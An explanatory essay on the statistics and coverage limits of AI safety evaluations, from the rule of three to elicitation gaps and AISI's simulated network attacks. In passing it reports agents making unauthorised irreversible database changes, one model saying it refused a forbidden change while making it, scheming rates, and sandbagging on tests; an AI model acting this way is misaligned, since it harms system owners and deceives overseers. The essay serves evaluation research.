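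Testing many capabilities creates more chances to clear one wrongly. If a model had 20 capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, and testers ran a separate 5% test on each, they would wrongly clear at least one about 64% of the time. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20, so ruling out a 1% rate takes 597 clean trials per capability. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching version of the rule of three. When testers look for *M* behaviours in the same *n* trials, the bound is ln(*M*/0.05)/*n*, or about 6/*n* when *M* is 20.

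The developer needs the correction if it reports whichever capabilities pass, but not if it makes a claim only when all 20 pass. In that case, if even one capability were at the threshold, all 20 would pass at most 5% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report in their abstract that several widely cited evaluations, which they do not name there, were too small for the thresholds their policy claims implied. This finding depends heavily on the thresholds they used, because an evaluation too small to rule out a success rate of 0.1% may be large enough to rule out 10%, and policies such as OpenAI's definition of "Critical" do not specify a rate.

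The correction also requires a finite list of capabilities. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the list is open-ended, testers cannot fix a useful bound before seeing the data. They can still use the failures they have found to estimate how much they have missed. If many kinds of failure have turned up exactly once, there are probably more to find. In a classic estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trials.

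*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a stopping rule. The method gives an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure that remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. Li and colleagues tried it on records of real coding sessions with AI agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the next one had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind. A 10% chance is far above the rates that matter for catastrophic harm, and the method counts a deleted database and a trivial bug equally. Li and colleagues also point out that no amount of sampling can limit the expected damage from unseen failures if an undetectably rare one could do unlimited harm.

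### Repeated runs on the same tasks

Testers often accumulate many trials by running the same few tasks repeatedly. Repetition provides some information because a model's results vary from run to run, but usually less than the same number of runs on new tasks.

The loss depends on the within-task correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if every run on a task gives the same result. For *T* tasks with *R* runs each,

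effective trials = *TR* / (1 + (*R* − 1)ρ).

If 50 tasks are run ten times each, and the correlation ρ between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 500 runs are equivalent to 500/5.5, or about 91, independent trials. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), repeating one item can never make it worth more than 1/ρ independent trials, so repeating these 50 tasks more often could never raise the total above 100.

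By the rule of three, 500 independent clean trials would put an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, and 91 would put it at 3.3%. The second figure is approximate, because the formula for effective trials corrects the spread of an average and was not designed for the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends modelling how the failure rate varies between tasks. If it follows a beta distribution, a standard choice, the bound for this example is about 2%. If each task either always or never failed, running it ten times would reveal no more than running it once, and the bound would be 5.8%. Testers cannot tell from the clean result which of these is right. Without failures there is no variation from which to estimate the correlation, so they have to take it from other tests.

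Measured correlations between repeated runs are often high. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. The median correlation was 0.74, so 495 runs gave about as much information as 125 independent trials. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed about 80% of the time. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the uncertainty about any model's score by at most 23%. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times to measure the correlation, then using the rest of the budget for new problems. They used a setting that makes models' output less random than usual, so the correlation might be lower under other settings.

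Near-duplicate questions also reduce the effective sample size. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, has clusters of about 45 questions, with each cluster based on a single rule. The correlation within clusters is about 0.9, so the roughly 5,000 questions provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones.

Published reports rarely include enough detail to make the correction. Kaur reviewed nine developers' documents and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which gave a response judged more harmful than a refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been bad, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%.

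### One clean run of an agent

Repeating a test is more useful when a model's behaviour varies from run to run. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine models as agents on 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems. After each run, a program compared the database with its earlier state to check whether the agent had made unauthorised changes that nobody could properly undo. In one task, the agent had to wait for a review board's approval before changing a system.

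Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in five of 32 runs on that task. A single audit would therefore miss the damage 84% of the time (27 in 32). This figure covers one model on one task already known to go wrong, so it does not mean that 84% of audits miss a dangerous agent. Khurdi had designated this part of the study as exploratory in advance.

The main estimate of the miss rate is 80%, averaged over 13 combinations of a model and a task in which damage occurred. Among models held back for confirmation, the average was 57.5%, but it covered only five combinations, fewer than Khurdi's minimum of eight. Combinations in which damage was too rare to appear in the available runs, usually between eight and 32, did not enter the average, so the miss rate across all combinations that can cause damage is probably higher. The figures also do not show how often agents cause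 damage in ordinary work, because Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain.

At the observed rate, an auditor would need to run the task 18 times to have less than a 5% chance of missing Opus's damage. But that rate is based on only five damaging runs, so the true rate could be as low as 5.3%, in which case the auditor would need about 55 runs.

The title is a claim of absence, based on the finding that no combination did damage on every run. Khurdi applies the exact form of the rule of three to this claim. None of the five confirmatory combinations did damage on every run, but that result is still consistent with up to 45% of such combinations doing so. Khurdi therefore limits the claim to the tasks in the study.

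A result can also look clean because the scoring is wrong. In 12 of 16 runs on the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B said it had refused to make the forbidden change but made it anyway. Someone who graded only the transcripts would have recorded 12 safe refusals. If a scoring method catches only a share *s* of failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(*ns*), so a method that catches half of them doubles the bound.

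### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers cannot run hundreds of millions of trials, but they can learn more from each query than whether the model failed once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a query will produce a harmful output, even when the model refuses on the first try. For an exact sentence, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. For harmful answers of any wording, they sample many responses and count the harmful ones.

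They then look at how the worst query's probability, *q*, rises with the number of queries. They find that the score −ln(−ln *q*) tends to rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries increases tenfold, so they fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *q* by two thirds, so the line predicts a chance of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A developer could predict the danger even though the model might never have produced the output in the test.

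Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst few, was too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a large error for a release decision, but the rule of three gives no such forecast.

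The method needs assumptions that the rule of three does not. The ten worst test queries must lie on the same trend as the far rarer ones that cause trouble later. A surveyor who estimates the depth between soundings from the slope of the seabed makes a similar assumption, and the estimate is wrong wherever there is a boulder. The test queries and the later ones must also come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers change their requests in response to a model's answers, which their experiments did not cover. Their simulated deployments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test. They think the trend could extend to billions of queries, but they could not test this.

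### The distribution and the elicitation

The rule of three also applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled. Suppose a model misbehaves only in one language, which accounts for one in a million of the prompts in that distribution but nearly all the requests from one country. The model would very likely pass a test of 100,000 prompts, but people in that country could see the misbehaviour every day.

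Testers can allow for a mismatch between the test and actual use if they know how large it is. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. About 3,000 clean trials would then put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in use, instead of 0.1%. Li and colleagues' method makes a more exact correction by weighting each task by how common it is in use. But calculating the weights requires a list of everything people might ask a model, and there is no agreed list.

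Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real users' questions to chatbots. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' questions. This is unsurprising, since most users are not attackers, but no large public collection of real attackers' requests exists for a fairer comparison. Barnett and Thiergart argue more generally that a score predicts performance on other tasks from the same set, and real tasks do not come from a standardised set.

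The rate also depends on how the testers ran the model. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows was 5% with its original software and 71% with better software. More trials with the original software would only have measured the 5% more precisely.

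## Why a model's behaviour has no agreed coordinates

Hydrographers can report line spacing and the percentage of a bay surveyed because the seabed has two agreed coordinates and the bay has a known area. To say that an evaluation suite covered 40% of a model's possible behaviour, testers would need a comparable way to measure the distance between tests, and a total to compare the tests with.

A model's inputs have exact coordinates in one sense, because every prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens, so any test suite would cover practically none of them. Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar meaning, since adding "not" to a request can reverse it. Researchers have therefore tried coarser descriptions, based on hazards, task difficulty, test conditions or the kinds of behaviour seen so far.

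### Lists of hazards

Most attempts to measure coverage start from a list. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks. A Code of Practice from July 2025 names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It also lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that could contribute to these risks.

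In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) labelled all 194,955 questions from six well-known public benchmarks using this list. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, supplied 115,700 of them, and BBQ, a test of social bias, another 58,492. Experts first labelled 597 questions by hand. Three AI models then labelled the same questions, and the team used the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. A question could have several labels.

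| Capability in the EU Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Processing images, sound or video | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulation and deception | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools and computers | 191 |
| Learning adaptively | 169 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| CBRN weapons | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
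| AI research and development | 0 |

The top entry has 81% of the capability labels. That figure is inflated, because most of the entry's questions come from MMLU and describe a diagram or picture in words, so they don't test whether a model can interpret an image. The propensity labels are lopsided too. More than 100,000 questions count as tests of hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, mainly because the method treats any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

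The smallest counts are uncertain. Experts labelled 597 questions. If those counts are roughly right, there was only about a one in ten chance that any of these questions concerned offensive cyber, so we can't use the experts' labels to judge how well Gemini recognises such questions. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to explain, which seems right.

A more serious limitation is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues picked six that developers often cite in public reports, and they knew that companies also ran confidential tests, some with outside groups. The zeros therefore apply only to a few well-known benchmarks. They are little evidence of what developers tested in private, and they don't cover all public tests either. RepliBench, also from 2025, has 86 tasks on whether a model could copy itself to other computers, and SHADE-Arena tests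 whether a model can carry out sabotage while another system monitors it. Prandi and colleagues planned to extend their method to more benchmarks, but research from September 2026 still cites the 2025 version.

They also convert their counts into a percentage of coverage for each of the four risks. Manipulation gets 88%, cyberattacks 0.8% and loss of control 0.4%. These are shares of the questions, so adding another 195,000 history questions would halve the figure for cyberattacks without reducing how much they had been tested. The 88% for manipulation comes almost entirely from questions on hallucination and bias, and a model could pass all of them and still be very good at manipulating people. A chart can show what percentage of a bay has been surveyed because the bay's area doesn't depend on how many soundings people have taken.

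Evaluations that start from the same list of risks can still give pictures that differ a good deal. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) also start from the EU Code, but they choose 19 public benchmarks for their relevance to its four risks. Their 1,188 questions and tasks include some for every risk, though they admit that coverage is still uneven. Of the 12,039 responses that two AI graders both scored, 55% concerned manipulation and less than 5% concerned loss of control. These figures exclude questions with fixed answers. They also showed their online dashboard to 21 people. Twenty said they understood what a score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

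*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses a different list, with ten risks. It marks which risks each of 40 benchmarks addresses, and whether each risk is a main target or a secondary one. Together the benchmarks address most of the list, but in similar ways, mostly in artificial environments where the agent has a restricted set of tools. Li, Fung and colleagues warn that counting the benchmarks that address a risk often overstates how deeply anyone has tested it. NOAA's definition of a mapped cell has a similar weakness, because one sounding can satisfy it, but NOAA's cells, unlike the risk categories, are all the same size.

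Entries on a list of hazards have no size, so the percentage covered depends on how someone divides them. A suite that tests 8 of 10 hazards covers 80% of the list. If an editor splits one of the two untested hazards into five, the same suite covers 8 of 14, or 57%. By contrast, dividing a square of seabed into smaller squares doesn't change the surveyed share of the bay, because that share is measured by area.

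Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest a weight for each category, which would give the entries a size. The weight is how often real users ask about the category, multiplied by the share of those requests that the model does not refuse. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, this gives about one unrefused request about self-harm in 90,000 queries, and one about sexual content in 110. (The paper prints a figure equivalent to one in 830 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) These weights are sensible for everyday harms but would be a bad guide to weapons, because the people who want to build one send a tiny share of all queries and the category would get almost no weight.

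Yu and colleagues also reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, 33 search for new forms of known risks, five draw on problems already documented elsewhere in machine learning, and only two look for risks that nobody had foreseen. Only 72 include a statement of which risks they leave out. A list of risks makes such a statement easy to write, since the author only has to name the entries with no tests, but the statement will omit any hazard that isn't on the list.

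### Scales of difficulty

A list also doesn't show how far apart tasks are. Two cyber tasks fall under the same entry whether they are nearly identical or one is a beginner's exercise and the other is too hard for most experts. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate every question on 18 scales. Eleven concern mental abilities such as logical reasoning or attention, five concern branches of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Levels run from 0 to "5 or more". A puzzle about another person's false belief might be at level 4 for social reasoning and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

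An AI model assigns the levels by following written instructions. The resulting collection, called ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Researchers run a model on these questions and take its ability on each scale to be the level at which it gets half the questions right. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, they would predict failure, because the question needs 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

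This is the closest anyone has come to coordinates for AI tasks. Each question has a position, and each prediction for an untried question has a stated reason. The team tested the method by training a separate predictor for each of 15 models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right receives a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The average, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unseen tasks and 0.75 for unseen benchmarks. On unseen tasks and benchmarks, the method beat two others that worked directly from the text.

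Microsoft's web page about the ADeLe project makes a stronger claim, that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not the percentage of correct predictions and applies to new questions from familiar tasks. For unseen tasks, the AUROC was 0.85.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the drop on unseen benchmarks to their questions, which cover the space of possible demands poorly and are rarely hard enough to challenge the best models. The drop was indeed largest, at 0.05 to 0.11, for the models that reason step by step before answering. This is a problem for testing dangerous capabilities, where the most important questions are the hard ones that only the strongest models might solve.

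The space is also very large. Eighteen scales with six levels each make about 100 trillion possible profiles, so 16,108 questions can cover at most one in six billion of them. Many of those profiles probably match no real task, since demands on different scales tend to rise together. The paper reports that six of the scales predict nearly as well as all 18, but even six scales make 46,656 profiles, almost three times the number of questions.

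Researchers don't agree on the number of scales, let alone what they should measure. The ADeLe Team, in an article promoting the method, lists studies that found one, two or three underlying abilities in language models. Those studies used statistical patterns in models' test results to identify abilities, so the number they found depended on the models and tests they included. An ability that nearly every model has, or that nearly every model lacks, does not show up because it explains none of the differences between them. This would include any dangerous capability that no current model has. The ADeLe Team chose its scales in advance to avoid the problem, but the OECD and Google DeepMind have each since published a different set. The team thinks the initial choice matters little as long as researchers check how well the scales predict real results. That may be true for prediction, but the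 coverage of two reports that used different scales would still not be comparable.

So far, scales of this kind work less well for agents, whose tasks involve many steps. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), the problem statement often conveys the full difficulty of a question-and-answer task, but not of a coding task for an agent. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) used the results of 497 agents to estimate the difficulty of 5,230 agent tasks from 17 benchmarks. They then tried to predict each task's difficulty without running any agent on it, using the task's description, an AI model's reasoning about it, and measures of other models' uncertainty while reading that reasoning.

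The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 for tasks from benchmarks in the training data and 0.23 for tasks from unseen benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions put every task in the right order. If difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, the predictions would pick the harder of two tasks from an unseen benchmark about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A tester would learn little from these predictions about how far an untried task is from the tested ones.

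When Krsteski and Meyer pooled the results of all their agents, a predictor that assigned the same difficulty to every task still had an AUROC of 0.72, because some agents are better than others. ADeLe avoids this problem by training a separate predictor for each model. Part of its 0.84 may still come from differences in difficulty between benchmarks, since a predictor given only each benchmark's average difficulty scored 0.81 in Krsteski and Meyer's data.

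### Combinations of conditions

People who test ordinary software can measure coverage without using distances. A program may have many settings, and a bug may appear only when two or three take particular values together. Combinatorial testing counts these small combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations of a chosen size that appear in a set of tests.

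Suppose testers describe each trial of an AI model by ten conditions, such as the language, the length of the conversation and the tools available, and allow four values for each. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten conditions and 120 ways to choose three, so the totals are

complete combinations: 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

pairs of values: 45 × 4² = 720

triples of values: 120 × 4³ = 7,680.

Each trial covers 45 pairs. Covering all 720 pairs takes at least 16 trials, and a good design needs only a few more. Therefore, 100 well-chosen trials could achieve 100% coverage of pairs while testing less than 0.01% of the complete combinations.

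That can be good enough for software because most bugs depend on only a few settings. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four values could find more than 90% of failures. A fault that needs five particular values can still go undetected. In the example, a random trial has a one in 1,024 chance of combining those five, so 1,000 random trials would miss the fault about 38% of the time. No similar figure exists for how many conditions a language model's dangerous behaviour usually depends on, and a long, carefully built attack may need dozens of details to be right.

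One test of a combination is usually enough for ordinary software, which tends to do the same thing each time. A language model's behaviour varies, and by the exact form of the rule of three, one clean trial is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. With 1,000 random trials, each pair of values would appear about 62 times. If all 62 were clean, the upper limit on that pair's failure rate, averaged over the other conditions, would be about 5%.

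Someone also has to choose the conditions and their values. *Systematic Training and Testing* points out that anything continuous must be reduced to a finite set of values. For language, four values would have to represent thousands of languages, and it isn't clear what four values of "wording" would be. Suppose someone later thinks of an eleventh condition, such as whether the prompt contains an image, and the suite has only used one of its four values. The number of pairs rises to 880, of which the suite covers 760, so coverage falls from 100% to 86%. That still sounds high for a suite that has never varied the new condition. Listing coverage separately for each condition would show the gap.

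Still, once testers agree on the conditions, the count is exact. Two laboratories using the same ten conditions could compare their test suites and see which pairs of conditions neither had tried. Lists and difficulty scales don't currently give as clear an answer.

### Kinds of behaviour not yet seen

Lists, scales and combinations all require someone to name the categories before testing. The Good–Turing estimate from the previous section works from the results instead, dividing the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. Turing and Good devised it in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists now use it to judge how many more genomes to sequence.

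Suppose a developer reviews 2,000 randomly chosen sessions with an AI agent. Each session contains at most one failure, and 40 kinds of failure occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next session will show a new kind is 40/2,000, or 2%. This is because a session picked at random from the 2,000 would have shown a new kind, had it come last, only if its failure appeared in no other session, which is true of 40 of them. If the developer reviews another 2,000 sessions and only 20 kinds occur exactly once across all 4,000, the estimate drops to 20/4,000, or 0.5%.

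This gives a percentage of a well-defined total. In the first example, about 98% of future sessions should show nothing of a new kind, and the developer can estimate this without knowing how many kinds exist. For random samples the estimate is also nearly unbiased, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the bias shrinks in proportion to the number of observations.

But the method requires every observation to be an independent, random draw from the same source. An evaluation suite almost never meets that requirement, so the estimate can reflect how the testers chose their prompts. Testers might know 20 attacks and write 100 variations of each. If each attack always produces its own kind of failure, no kind appears exactly once, and the formula puts the chance of a new kind at zero, even though the testers have learned nothing about a twenty-first attack. If another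 team makes each attack as different as possible from the last, nearly every failure will be a new kind, and the estimate will be close to 100%.

The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the failures. If reviewers sorted the failures in the example under ten broad headings, every heading used might contain more than one failure, and the estimate would fall from 2% to zero. Treating every small difference as a new kind of failure would raise it. So the estimate still depends on categories, because someone has to decide after the tests which failures are of the same kind.

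Random samples of real use come much closer to meeting the requirement than evaluation suites do. But they can be collected only once people are using the model, and they cover only how those people use it.

### Do similar tests give similar results?

A surveyor who knows that the seabed slopes gently can estimate the depth between soundings. Even without exact coordinates, testers could similarly estimate a model's behaviour between tests if small changes to a test produced only small changes in behaviour. The evidence on this is mixed.

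Rewording questions alone seems to have little effect on average scores. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on the original questions and on several altered versions, for example with different words, a more casual or formal style, or a request to reconsider the first answer. They also embedded each question in a longer scenario with made-up documents and some pressure to complete a task. The table shows four of the models, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.

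| Model | Original | Reworded | In a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| GLM 5 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 |

Rewording changed no model's average score by more than 3.5 points. Emmerson and colleagues put more weight on a different measure, which takes each question's worst score across all the altered versions. On this measure, the models scored about 15 to 37 points below their averages.

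Chance could produce much of those falls, even though they look like evidence of hidden danger in small changes of wording. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time whatever the wording. It would answer all five versions of a question safely only 59% of the time, so its worst-case score would be 31 points below its average even though the wording had no effect. Running each version several times would show how much of the fall is due to wording. Some of the altered questions also asked for something different. A person who checked 96 of them judged that 83% kept the original harm, but that only two thirds of those about manipulation did.

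The scenarios are better evidence, because they changed the averages. GLM 5 and Qwen 3.7 Flash scored within about a point of each other on the original questions and 21 points apart in the scenarios. A scenario is a large change, though. In the example Emmerson and colleagues print, the model's instructions describe it as working without ethical constraints. But the same change made some models behave more safely and others much less safely, and that difference in direction matters more here than the size of the effect. Two tests can therefore be close together for one model and far apart for another, whereas the distance between two soundings is the same for every ship.

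Sometimes changing a single condition greatly changes a model's behaviour. Li, Fung and colleagues describe a study in which removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. A tester who left out that tool and ran 50 trials would have had about a 22% chance of seeing no scheming. The same paper also cites work in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30 to 70% once the text they were handling exceeded 100,000 tokens. Most people would not think that removing a tool or using a longer document makes it a different kind of test.

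Ability can be uneven too. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that models of the time could solve very hard college mathematics and still fail at some basic arithmetic. Results can also change abruptly along a single scale of difficulty. *DeskCraft* (2026) tests agents on professional computer work at three levels of difficulty. At the middle level, Kimi-K2.6 completed 41.0% of tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 40.7%. At the top level, Kimi-K2.6 completed 21.6% and GPT-5.4 completed 9.5%. The middle-level results alone gave no reason to expect that one model would do more than twice as well as the other at the top level.

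Long tasks make such jumps more likely, because small errors accumulate. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps to attack. If a model completed each step 90% of the time and could not retry, it would finish the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. A modest improvement at each step could therefore turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. Testers could predict this change from tests of single steps if they ran enough trials to tell 90% from 99% and multiplied the success rates instead of averaging them.

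Results from one kind of safety test also seem to be a poor guide to results from another. Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and models that break rules to reach a goal. To measure how well the four rankings agreed, they used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical, and got 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the agreement was, if anything, worse than chance, though with only 12 models the difference could easily be due to luck. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the benchmarks measure different things, but a developer still cannot use a good result on one to make up for what another leaves untested.

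*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports that people have also found harmful behaviour in a released model by writing to it in languages that English-language benchmarks do not cover. How close a prompt in another language is to its English translation depends on how the model learned the two languages, and testers usually find out only by trying both.

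## Tests that understate ability and systems that change

In 1992 the *Rude* returned to the spot where a 1939 survey had measured a depth of 39 feet, and it measured 39 feet again. A failed trial of an AI model is less dependable, even for the exact task the testers chose. It shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompt, tools and computing time it had. The model might complete the same task with a better prompt, better tools or more computing time.

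On an electronic chart, the closest equivalent to a test that understates ability is the entry "no bottom found at value shown". Surveyors use it where they let out all their line and the lead never touched the seabed. The water is at least as deep as the line was long, so the entry would be almost useless without the length. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, similarly argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one test setup if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited the ability.

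The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score and what it could achieve with full effort. It can arise because the tools are poor, the budget is small, or the model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Even a test that leaves no gap can go out of date if someone later finds a better way to use the model.

### More computing time and better tools

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, measured how much a model's score depends on its compute budget. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model tried each task ten times with the same simple supporting software. In five of the ten attempts, they told the model whether each answer it submitted was right. The table compares scores at the usual published budget with scores at a larger one.

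| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

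The two large gains should be read with caution. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model could submit up to 999 answers and got full credit if any of them was right. The gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct and 8.3 when it was not. Someone with a hard chemistry question usually has nobody to say which of 20 answers is right, but an intruder gets this kind of feedback because each attempt to break in either works or fails.

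HealthBench scores barely rose even with more than 600 times the usual budget, so a low score does not always mean that a system could score much higher.

Larger token budgets help more on cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

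Until November 2025, a larger token budget rarely made much difference, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. A tester who concluded from those models that small budgets were enough would have been wrong about the next generation. Cost is a weak reason to keep budgets small, at least for short tasks. AISI's runs of 50 million tokens averaged about $10 each, so five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550.

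McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. All ten models that took AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks met their test for continued growth at 50 million tokens. But the test is easy to meet, since two late successes in a model's 355 runs would be enough. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because the model may have reached the limit of its ability, or a time limit or clumsy software may be holding it back.

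Better tools can matter as much as more computing time. For example, Naptime's tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5% to 71%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a similar gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose success rate on a set of programming problems was 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation.

More recently, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on breaking into a defended corporate network. It gave them no supporting software, to see what each could do alone. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the whole attack. The firm then gave attack software to a model it had ranked 15th, and that model matched the leader, according to Constantin (2026) in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. A government that had used the ranking to decide which models to restrict would probably not have restricted that one.

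### What happened on Zero Energy

A pass or fail on AISI's hardest simulated company network can depend on many conditions. The institute spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the company's research computers, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

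| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The calculation behind the rule of three also applies when every run succeeds, so 12 successes in 12 runs rule out a success rate below 78% on this network, at 95% confidence.

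Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a similar company. The network had automated protection software, but no security staff watched for intruders. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI treats the result as if the attacker already had a foothold, and plans to test attacks with and without a foothold separately in the next version.

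AISI had also switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do. This is the right choice for measuring ability, because refusals would otherwise have been mixed in with failures. The results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with either Astra model.

The models were also held back because they had no internet access and the company had no real users to trick or cloud systems to attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve them. That description is fair for the models' ability on this network, but the results don't show that the models would do at least as well against a company with a security team, because AISI did not test whether they could avoid detection.

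GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret. If it had the same head start from the router mistake, its failure is slightly stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. But AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

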